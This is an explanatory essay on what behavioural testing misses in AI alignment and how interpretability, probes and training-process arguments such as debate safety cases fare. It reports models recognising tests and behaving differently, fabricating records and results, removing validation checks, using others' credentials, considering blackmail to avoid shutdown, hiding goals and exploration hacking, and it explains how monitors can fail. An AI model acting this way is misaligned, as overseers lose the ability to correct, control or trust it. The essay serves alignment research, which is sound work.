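# Which AI Alignment Failures Would Each Kind of Non-Behavioural Evidence Miss?

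## What does behavioural testing leave open, and what other evidence is there?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. Today's systems are mostly large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text and then from practice on tasks. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run them as agents, with access to files, browsers and program code. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, and nothing in it is labelled to show what the system is aiming at.

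Developers therefore judge alignment mostly from behavioural evidence, which comes from an AI system's outputs and actions, in tests or in use. OpenAI collects three kinds, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026): results on fixed sets of tasks, observations from training and internal use, and the findings of auditing agents, which are AI systems that search for violations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) lists violations these agents found, in which models used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that stood in the way, and made up records without telling the user.

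But OpenAI also says it wants models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test". Testing leaves three large gaps. A model may recognise that it is being tested. The condition that sets off a failure may never come up during testing. And nobody can safely offer a powerful system a real chance to seize control to see whether it declines.

Non-behavioural evidence comes from the system's internals, its training, its design or a mathematical proof. It is unclear whether these four sources together cover what testing leaves open or fail in the same cases.

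### Models that recognise the test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. To measure it, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each was. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three closed-source families.

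Li and colleagues treat such figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, because a model that cannot tell the two apart when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which the study did not check.

A study that OpenAI published in November 2026 measured how often models say they are being tested without being asked. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' reasoning on a safety test about respecting warnings with their reasoning in comparable real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They wrote the same in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

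Counting a model's written remarks probably underestimates how often it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. With it, the company found signs of unspoken test awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions in coding, on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. The tool sometimes invents details, so the difference between tests and real use is more reliable than any single reading.

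In the OpenAI study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so a model that spots a test does not always behave better in it. Success depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they guessed correctly, but in 22.8% of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real sessions only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

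Other results fit the common fear that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt opened with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and the post describes it as very tentative. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do.

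So the size and even the direction of the distortion vary across models and tests, and developers do not always publish an estimate. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the document for giving little or no indication of which way those choices went or how much they changed.

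Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, faced the same difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, and in 50.6% at the maximum reasoning setting. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

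### Rare conditions and the rule of three

Set recognition aside and suppose that a model behaves in tests exactly as it does in use. A clean record still says less than it seems to. If a system fails on any one test with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve:

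$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a system passes every test, statisticians can estimate an upper bound on its failure rate by dividing three by the number of tests, which is called the rule of three. After 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.03% with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were higher, the system would pass them all less than one time in twenty. A system that fails at exactly that rate and handles a million requests a day would fail about 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires about three million tests without a failure.

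OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated workspace, and had a monitor grade the model's conduct for severity. The monitor flagged nothing at the highest level, which is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags is below 0.0055%, or about one task in 18,000. This limit applies to the rate of such misbehaviour only if the monitor catches every case. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there.

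The rule's second condition, which is harder to satisfy, is that the tests must be a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use. OpenAI warns that its internal coding traffic differs from what outside customers do. Apollo's results on the same model show that even a small change in the prompts can break the condition. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 control runs, which bounds the rate at 0.015%. The prompts in those runs explained what harm inaccurate data would do. In 10,000 baseline runs, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, or eleven times the bound. The bound was calculated correctly, but it applied only to prompts like those in the control runs.

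Rare triggers make the problem worse. If a failure appears only under a condition that comes up once in a million requests, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including that condition. If the trigger is a phrase that someone chose in secret, random sampling will in practice never include it. Auditing agents can do better because they search where they expect trouble. But as RBC-Ukraine notes, what auditors find depends on their access and resources, and it does not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

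### The test that nobody can run

Some situations are too dangerous to include in the sample. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He counts an input as dangerous if it makes going rogue a real option with a real prospect of success, and as safe otherwise. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, but they need the good behaviour to carry over to dangerous ones. They cannot check that it does without giving the system a real chance to go rogue. If the system takes that chance and humans lose control, they cannot correct the error and try again.

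Carlsmith does not think this alone makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had the chance. Engineers also landed people on the moon on the first safety-critical attempt. And a system only needs to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, not on every possible one.

He worries about several complications that come with advanced AI. Even on safe inputs, evaluators may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad because the work is too complicated for them to judge. They may also see bad behaviour and fail to train it away. Some safe inputs are unavailable. For example, nobody can test how a model acts in a world where someone has really cured cancer. The system may work against the test. The network is opaque, so developers have to infer its aims from outside. There are also fewer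 safe inputs as systems grow more capable, because a system that can hack or manipulate well has dangerous options in more situations.

Carlsmith's 2024 essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* ties the first critical try to the point at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they attempted it. One system might reach that position alone, or several might reach it together, with or without coordinating. Developers might not know when this happens, and each more powerful system would bring another critical try. Carlsmith argues that society should try to keep any single system from ever reaching that position, which would eliminate one version of the problem.

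Several critics quoted in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* think that talk of a single critical try underrates ordinary trial and error. They mainly argue that models will probably attempt deception before they are good at it, so researchers will get to catch it, study it and improve their methods while the stakes are low. Carlsmith agrees that people can learn from lesser failures. The remaining disagreement is over whether the low-stakes cases resemble the high-stakes one closely enough, and they resemble it least when a model hides its aims.

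More testing does little to distinguish an aligned model from one that hides its misalignment well. Each passed test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by $a/h$, where $a$ is the chance that an aligned model passes and $h$ is the chance that a hiding one does. A model that hides well passes about as often as an aligned one, so the ratio is close to 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, even ten thousand passes leave the odds unchanged.

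### Four sources that do not rest on behaviour

Interpretability methods read or explain a network's internal computation. In Anthropic's translation tool, for example, one copy of a model turns an internal state into a sentence, a second copy tries to rebuild the state from that sentence alone, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The hope is to learn a model's goals even when its behaviour doesn't reveal them. In one case where a Claude model had cheated on a training task, Anthropic reported that the tool's readings showed the model thinking about how to avoid detection.

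A training-process argument holds that a model is likely or unlikely to be aligned because of how its developers trained it. Many networks would do equally well on the same training data, and some of them would behave badly elsewhere. The network that developers get depends on inductive bias, which is a training method's tendency to find some solutions that fit the data rather than others. If the usual methods favour networks that simply do the task, developers have a reason for confidence before they run any tests, but if those methods favour networks that do the task as a cover for something else, there is reason for alarm even when a model passes every test.

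A formal proof is a machine-checkable derivation that a system, as modelled, meets a written specification. Its main advantage over testing is that it can cover every input of a certain kind, including the one-in-a-million input, so the rule of three does not apply.

Capability-limiting design is meant to make a harmful act impossible for the system. A developer might run a model on a machine with no network connection, or let it choose only from a short list of permitted actions. This requires no knowledge of the model's goals, so in principle it works equally well on an honest model and a dishonest one.

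Any of these kinds of evidence can miss a failure in two ways. One is silence, where the method yields no result that bears on the failure. For example, a proof about a robot's braking distance doesn't show whether its planner lies to the operator. The other is false reassurance, as when an interpretability tool indicates that a model has no hidden aim when it does. False reassurance is usually more dangerous because it leads people to relax other precautions. Researchers can score a detection method on both by testing it on models they have trained to have a hidden behaviour. Developers who combine several sources of evidence present them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

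### Seven failure cases

Whether a source of evidence misses a failure depends on the failure. The seven cases below are ordered for this comparison and do not follow a published taxonomy.

| Failure case | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed goal | The model pursues an unwanted goal and behaves well because it expects tests. | A model that means to copy itself to an outside server ignores every chance to do so while it suspects that the server is fake. |
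| Penalty-avoiding reward seeking | The model seeks reward and has learned to avoid getting caught, not to avoid the bad act. | A coding agent stops faking results only in the files that a grader reads. |
| Misgeneralised goal | The model learned a goal that matches the intended one in training and parts from it in new situations; it conceals nothing. | An assistant that learned to satisfy whoever is typing serves its company well until a fraudster sits down at the keyboard. |
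| Planted behaviour | Someone trained in a harmful behaviour that appears only under a rare condition. | A programming model writes a security hole whenever a certain firm's name appears in the file. |
| Wrong specification | The system does what someone specified, rewarded or proved, and that is harmful. | An OpenAI agent took a user's order to send no Slack messages to cover monitoring notices too, and switched off security alerts, as Infobae reports. |
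| Later change | The system changes after its assessment, through memory, further training or contact with other systems. | An assistant that passed its tests in March starts skipping approvals in May because of notes that another agent left in its memory. |
| Unexpected capability | The system can do something its designers believed they had excluded. | A model without internet access reaches the internet through the server that supplies its software updates. |

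Behavioural testing misses these failures for different reasons. A concealed goal and penalty-avoiding reward seeking are both harder to detect when a model can recognise that someone is checking. Tests miss planted behaviour because its trigger is rare, and a misgeneralised goal because it appears in new situations. If the specification is wrong, the tester may see the harmful act and mark it as a pass, since the test and the system share the same mistaken standard. Even a perfect test does not cover later changes to the system. Contact with other agents can be enough to change a model's behaviour. On a simulated message board that OpenAI had filled with improper instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did not follow them at all. An unexpected capability may go unseen because nobody thought to test for it.

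One system can show several of these cases at once. A model might learn a slightly wrong goal with nothing to hide, realise during later training that its developers would correct it, and conceal the goal from then on. If it can also leave the machine meant to contain it, it shows three of the seven cases, and evidence that rules out one of them does not rule out the other two.

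## Which failures would interpretability miss?

A model that hides its aims well passes tests about as often as an aligned one. But it still computes its answers inside the network, and if it is planning around a test, some part of that computation presumably represents the test and the plan. Interpretability researchers try to read that part directly.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has an activation, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a concept as a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the "French" direction, the more strongly the model represents something French. Interpretability methods differ in how they get from activations to a claim such as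 "the model believes this is a test".

### How the methods produce a finding

A probe is a small classifier for one concept. To detect false statements, for example, researchers collect a few hundred texts in which the model states something false and a few hundred in which it states something true, run the model on all of them, and record the activation $h$ at one layer. Then they fit a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for the false statements and low for the true ones. Computing the score on new text takes almost no compute, so developers can run a probe on every request.

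Probing for a concept assumes that the concept has a direction, that the direction stays the same in new situations, and that the labelled texts differ only in the concept. The last assumption fails easily. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that probes detect correlations. If most of the false statements in the training set came from fiction, a probe meant to detect falsehood may have learned to detect fiction. Even an accurate probe may pick up information that the network holds but doesn't use.

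A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rests on the idea of superposition, which is that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, as long as only a few are active at once. The autoencoder is itself a small network with two layers. An encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers $f$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In its common form:

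$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the loss, which penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many entries at once. The columns of $W_d$ are directions that together form a dictionary of features. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. This produces findings such as "the feature labelled 'deception' was active here".

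The dictionary must contain a feature for the concept, and that feature must be labelled correctly. Sharkey and colleagues report that a dictionary's features depend heavily on the data it was trained on. Dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats had one.

Other methods describe an activation in sentences. Researchers can insert the activation into a prompt and have the model itself explain it, train a second model to answer questions about activations, or use Anthropic's translation tool. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares these methods with ones that need less compute. Sentences can express how concepts relate to each other, which a probe's score can't, but they take far more compute to produce and may contain fabricated details.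 The rebuilding step in Anthropic's tool only partly limits fabrication, because a description can contain enough truth to rebuild the activation and still include a false detail.

### A concept spread over many directions

These methods work best when a concept has one direction to itself. A small calculation shows what happens when it doesn't.

Take a model with 4,096 dimensions in which 50 other features are active, each of size 1 and each pointing in a random direction. Each adds a random amount to a reading along any given direction, with mean zero and variance 1/4,096. Together they produce noise of

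$$\sqrt{50/4096} \approx 0.11$$

If the model holds a concept of size 1 in a single direction, a reading along that direction gives 1, about nine times the noise. Suppose instead that the model splits the concept evenly over 100 orthogonal directions. The squares of the parts must add up to 1, so each part is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, which is below the noise. About 18% of directions that carry nothing would give a reading that high by chance, so someone who checked the directions one at a time would find nothing worth reporting.

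A probe trained on the whole activation can still recover the concept if the pattern is always the same. The concept is spread out only relative to the directions someone chose to check, $v_1, \dots, v_{100}$, and a fixed combination of these is itself a direction, $w = (v_1 + \dots + v_{100})/10$. A reading along $w$ adds up the hundred parts of 0.1, each weighted by 0.1, and gives $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$. The noise along $w$ is still 0.11, as it is along any other direction.

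To find $w$, researchers need labelled examples. Suppose they subtract the average of $n$ activations without the concept from the average of $n$ activations with it. If the other features vary at random between examples, the error in this difference has length about $10/\sqrt{n}$, while the true pattern has length 1. With 100 examples of each kind, a reading along the estimated direction gives about 0.7, still more than six times the noise, but with four of each it gives about 0.2, less than twice the noise.

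The probe fails if the signs of the hundred parts vary independently from one context to the next, because the parts then average out to zero and no single direction recovers the concept. Researchers could instead add up the squares of the hundred readings. This sum would rise from about 1.2 to about 2.2 when the concept is present, but they would need to know which hundred directions to use.

The probe also fails if the parts lie in different places, because a probe that reads one layer gets only the part stored there. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that models spread some representations over several layers, or over separate attention heads, which are the components that move information between tokens. Many concepts seem to have their own directions, which is why probes work as often as they do. It is not yet known whether deceptive intent is one of them.

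### What the dictionary leaves out

No dictionary of features rebuilds activations perfectly. Researchers measure the loss by replacing a model's activations with the rebuilt versions and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Sharkey and colleagues cite one such test, in which a dictionary of 16 million features made GPT-4's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. In the much older GPT-2 small, rebuilt activations lowered performance by 10% when the dictionary was trained on data for one task, and by 40% when it was trained on the full range of text.

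Both tests date from 2024, and newer dictionaries may do better. Larger dictionaries reduce the error but take more compute. Size alone doesn't solve the problem, because a dictionary with one entry for every activation would rebuild them all without explaining any of them. Researchers can also predict much of the error from the activation itself, so the dictionaries probably miss some kinds of structure systematically.

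A dictionary can score highly and still miss a concept. In the worked example, a concept of size 1 among 50 others accounts for about 2% of the activation's variance, so a dictionary could explain 98% of the variance and leave that concept out. These scores also measure how well a method reconstructs the network's states, and a method can do that well without explaining how the network gets from one state to the next. Sharkey and colleagues treat explaining those transitions as a separate unsolved problem.

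### Words a model is ready to say

The most detailed measurements from 2026 concern one kind of content, the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find them. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activation at token $t$ would change the model's final state at that token and at later ones, and they averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

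$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's own output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Because $J_\ell$ is averaged over prompts, it leaves out whatever is particular to one prompt. Each word has a direction, and the J-space is the set of states that can be built from a small number of these directions.

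In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model studied, about 25 of these directions were active at a time in the middle layers. These directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

That small share strongly affects the model's answers. The researchers asked the model to think of, for example, a sport and then name it, and they altered its internal representation before it answered. For each concept, they separated the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variance, from the rest. Swapping in the J-space part of a different concept put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space contents, the model still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on problems that require several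 unwritten reasoning steps dropped close to zero.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, as he describes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory overwhelming but is not convinced of every detail.

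The most useful result for alignment comes from a blackmail test in which the model plays an office assistant. The assistant learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before the model had written anything, its J-space contained "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

In 180 runs the model never attempted blackmail, which by the rule of three puts the rate below 1.7%. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments connected with testing. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. In the large majority of these runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The 1.7% bound was therefore valid only for a model that suspected a test. Removing the directions may disturb the model in other ways,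 so the 7% doesn't predict how often it would attempt blackmail in real use.

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it finds almost nothing readable in roughly the first third of the layers. This may be a fact about the model or a weakness of the tool. Anthropic, where Gurnee and colleagues work, notes that most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. A misaligned habit that training has made routine might not involve it either. The researchers therefore do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to monitor alignment.

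### Inactive dispositions and missing labels

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-lens on two models with implanted behaviours. Other researchers had trained one of them to cheat on coding tasks, and it had become misaligned more broadly. When it received an ordinary coding request, such as writing code to check credit card numbers, words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" filled the lens's readout at the start of the answer. A baseline model showed essentially none of these words. But the lens gave no signal on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who had asked only general questions would have cleared the model.

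No method that reads activations can detect a disposition that is inactive on the inputs examined. Reading activations instead of outputs doesn't make random inputs any more likely to include a rare trigger.

The other model had been trained to exploit the biases of the automated graders that score answers in training, and to conceal this aim from users. By contrast, its readout consistently included "reward" and "bias", even for questions as neutral as "What is 17 times 23?", while a baseline model's never did. So some dispositions leave a trace on nearly every input. It is unclear which of the two patterns a goal would follow if it arose by itself.

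The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold a disposition even when it is inactive. Methods that analyse weights could therefore detect inactive dispositions in principle, but Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have studied weights much less than activations.

Researchers may also fail to recognise what they find, because networks do not have to use human concepts. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers worked out the strategy only in retrospect. Image models have identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A dictionary may well contain a feature for a concept like that, but the person naming it may see no connection between the texts or pictures that activate it.

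The J-lens has a similar problem. It shows "prompt injection", a trick in which someone hides instructions for a model in the text it reads, only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". At some positions the top words make no sense to the researchers, who do not know whether these words reflect noise, concepts without a name or something they have failed to understand.

Clear words can also mislead, because the readout lists concepts without showing how they fit together. In the blackmail test, "fake" indicated that the model suspected a test. When Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results, the same word referred to the results, although the model then misled the user by ignoring them and reporting invented research progress instead. The word appeared again when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. A monitor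 that flagged "fake" would raise an alarm in all three situations, but the word referred to the model's own deception only in the last.

### Unknown error rates and the problem of proving absence

Researchers need cases with known answers to set an alarm threshold or measure how often a tool is wrong. They have many examples of models making false statements about a task, but few if any confirmed cases of a model developing a lasting goal by itself and concealing it. So they calibrate their tools on models with deliberately implanted behaviours, which may be easier to detect than behaviours that develop on their own.

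The cheating model was trained first on invented documents that described ways to cheat, and then on coding tasks. The deception words were already strong after the documents alone, so part of what the J-lens detected may have been the documents' subject. A goal that arose without such documents might leave a weaker signal. Larger collections of implanted-behaviour models, such as AuditBench, allow more systematic scoring but do not remove this doubt.

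Uncertain error rates matter most when a tool finds nothing. Suppose a method raises an alarm on 60% of models that have a hidden goal and on 5% of models that don't. An alarm multiplies the odds that the model has a hidden goal by $0.60/0.05 = 12$. A clean result multiplies the odds that it has none by only $0.95/0.40 \approx 2.4$, so someone who was 80% confident that the model was aligned would become about 90% confident. If the method catches only 5% of the hidden goals that arise naturally, the same as its false alarm rate, a clean result would leave that person at 80%.

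Understanding more of the model would leave less room for a hidden goal, but nobody knows how much would be enough. Nanda asks whether it should be 90%, 99% or 99.99%. In theory, developers could discard whatever they had not explained and run only the rest, but with the GPT-4 dictionary that would have meant running a much weaker model. Even then, the rebuilt activations might carry information in the exact strengths of their features, which the labels do not capture.

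### Nanda's doubts and ARC's bet

Nanda used to believe that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can produce whatever outputs its developers want to see, but its internal computations should be much harder to fake. He now thinks this argument gives too little weight to the flaws of interpretability compared with those of behavioural testing.

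He is also concerned about what he calls the long tail. Models seem to contain some clean, understandable structure and a large mess of special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that deception belongs to the clean part, but he can't be sure. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that the available tools cannot read.

Nanda does not want researchers to give up. He recommends probes that need little compute as a first layer of monitoring that can trigger more intensive checks, and he thinks even a weak tool adds value if its errors differ from those of other methods. In his 2026 commentary, he applies the same standard to the J-lens. He expects it to help auditors think of explanations they would otherwise miss. He also expects many false positives, and he does not expect it to flag everything important, which he says basically no existing interpretability technique does.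 He is less certain about the future, mainly because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is pursuing a much more ambitious form of interpretability, which its executive director, Paul Christiano, describes in *Returning to ARC*. ARC wants to explain mechanistically why a network behaves as it does in training, use that explanation to predict how the network will behave in new situations, and then use the predictions to define a better training objective.

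Christiano uses "mechanistic explanation" to mean more than a list of active concepts. If someone gives GPT-5.6 maths problems generated from a simple recipe, researchers can measure how many it solves, but nobody can derive that number by analysing how the network works. In physics and mathematics, people can usually derive such results. For example, if simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, researchers may be surprised at first, but they eventually find an analysis that approximately matches the result.

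The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behaviour of a network with trillions of parameters. Christiano considers this "very likely to be true". The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Training now finds far more complicated patterns automatically, and ARC hopes that a similar automatic search can find the explanations. Christiano puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50".

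Nanda's long tail is directly relevant to the second bet. If much of a network's behaviour comes from thousands of unrelated special cases, an explanation has to cover them one by one. The history of mathematics is then a weaker reason for optimism, because mathematicians mostly choose problems that have some order to find.

If ARC succeeded, several of the blind spots would shrink. An explanation of why a model tells the truth in training might show that it does so because it believes it is in training. Researchers could then predict its lies elsewhere before observing any. They could also estimate the rate of events too rare to appear in a sample. Because an explanation yields numbers, they could compare it with experiments to learn where it falls short, at least for behaviour common enough to measure.

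Christiano, who believes in ARC's project enough to lead it, gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. These odds are a reason to fund the research, but a developer deciding now whether to release a model can't rely on it.

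### Best and worst cases for interpretability

Interpretability is best suited to catching concealed goals. A model that behaves well because it expects a test has to represent the test, and probably also what it would do otherwise, on the same inputs that developers examine. In the blackmail test, interpretability revealed both suspicion of a test and thoughts of coercion before the model had written anything. This advantage shrinks if the model becomes so practised at concealment that it no longer needs to reason deliberately about it.

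Researchers can also look for signs of penalty-avoiding reward seeking, since the model has to keep track of how its work will be graded. But developers have to keep the detector out of training, because penalising a model whenever a probe raises an alarm may teach it to avoid the alarm, which is how this failure arises.

A planted behaviour or an unexpected capability may leave no trace in the activations if the trigger never appears, or the model never uses the capability, during the examination. When the model does use the capability, a readout can reveal it, as when the J-lens showed Sonnet 4.5 recognising a protein's function from its raw sequence. Researchers also have to repeat their checks to catch changes that happen after the examination. A probe takes little enough compute to run all the time, so it might catch a model that starts misbehaving because of something in its memory.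 But further training can shift the directions that the probe relies on, and researchers then have to fit it again.

A misgeneralised goal is harder to catch. As long as only honest employees use the assistant that learned to satisfy whoever is typing, its activations may look just like those of an assistant that serves the company, and there is no deceit for a probe to detect. Current methods help only if somebody thinks to examine the model when the fraudster is using it. The kind of explanation ARC wants might reveal the difference in advance.

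Interpretability is least suited to catching a wrong specification. Suppose a company rewards an agent for every support ticket it closes, and the agent closes tickets without solving the customers' problems. A perfect reading of its activations would show that it is trying to close tickets, as the company specified, so someone would have to check whether the customers' problems were solved to see what is wrong.

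## Which failures would arguments from the training process miss?

The company that rewarded closed tickets could have predicted the result without looking inside the agent, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common. Arguments from the training process support predictions of this kind.

Arguments from the training process come in three forms. An incentive argument is that a model can score well in training only by behaving as intended, so a model that scores well is probably close to aligned. An inductive-bias argument is a prediction about which kind of network the training method is likely to find, out of all those that would score equally well. A data argument is that the training data contained nothing harmful, so the model had nothing harmful to learn from.

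### What an incentive argument has to establish

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) works through an incentive argument for a hypothetical, slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. Developers send the agent a question about AI research that would take people one or two weeks to work through. The agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger the paper examines is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

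People may be unable to judge work at this level well enough to reward it reliably, so the sketch has two AI systems debate each answer. One argues for a conclusion by breaking it into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They follow one line of argument down to a claim simple enough for a judge to assess. The judge is a model that imitates human judgement, and the outcome determines both systems' rewards. The debate is meant to make honesty the winning strategy. The safety case rests on four claims.

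The first is that training has taught both systems to play the game well enough that neither could gain much by changing its strategy. This fails if a system deliberately avoids certain moves, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training can reinforce only what a system tries, so a debater that never uses the argument that would expose a certain kind of sabotage won't learn to use it. When its reward levels off, training looks finished. Developers could freeze one debater, keep training the other against it, and check whether the frozen one's reward falls. But Buhl and colleagues don't know a robust way to rule out exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap.

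Playing well must also mean giving correct answers nearly all the time. Otherwise, training can succeed completely and still produce a system that wins with false answers. The judges might share a systematic bias, or a debater might present a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with the computing power available. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch wouldn't notice.

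The third claim is that the error rate stays low once the agent is in use. An agent might play honestly in training and stop afterwards, or it might meet questions unlike any it has seen. In the sketch, developers therefore keep training the agent during use, scoring its actions through debate and updating the model at regular intervals. This protection fails if the agent can do serious harm between updates.

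Finally, the remaining errors must be too few to cause a disaster. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and about ten of them (0.1%) are bad. If sabotage takes at least 50 well-chosen bad actions, the run is safe even if the agent coordinates all ten, but this error rate is too high if the agent finds a way to do it with five. The claim also fails if copies of the agent coordinate across runs, because their errors add up.

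Developers can use this argument without knowing what the agent wants. If all four claims hold, even an agent that cares only about reward will give correct answers, because those earn the most reward. But the argument works only where each mistake does little damage. On the dangerous inputs that Carlsmith describes, a single action could do serious damage, and the third and fourth claims both fail. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

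### Why reward does not fix the goal

Trainers calculate reward from what a model does, so two goals that lead to the same actions earn the same reward. Suppose that two goals call for different actions in only one situation in 100,000. The chance that a training set of 10,000 situations contains no such case is

$$(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

About 90% of the time, then, the training set gives no reason to prefer one goal to the other. If the model handles ten million situations in use, the goals will differ in about 100 of them. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300,000 training situations to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

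Even if training includes a case where the rewards for the two goals differ, that case may have little effect. Averaged over all situations, the difference is only one hundred-thousandth of its size in a single such case, and random variation in training can easily hide a difference that small.

The calculation also assumes that the revealing situations are as common in training as in use, but they may be missing from training altogether. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on video-game levels in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Both "get the coin" and "go right" had worked on every training level, so more levels of the same kind would not have helped. Similarly, if only honest employees took part in the assistant's training, more of the same training would not have stopped it from learning to satisfy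 whoever is typing.

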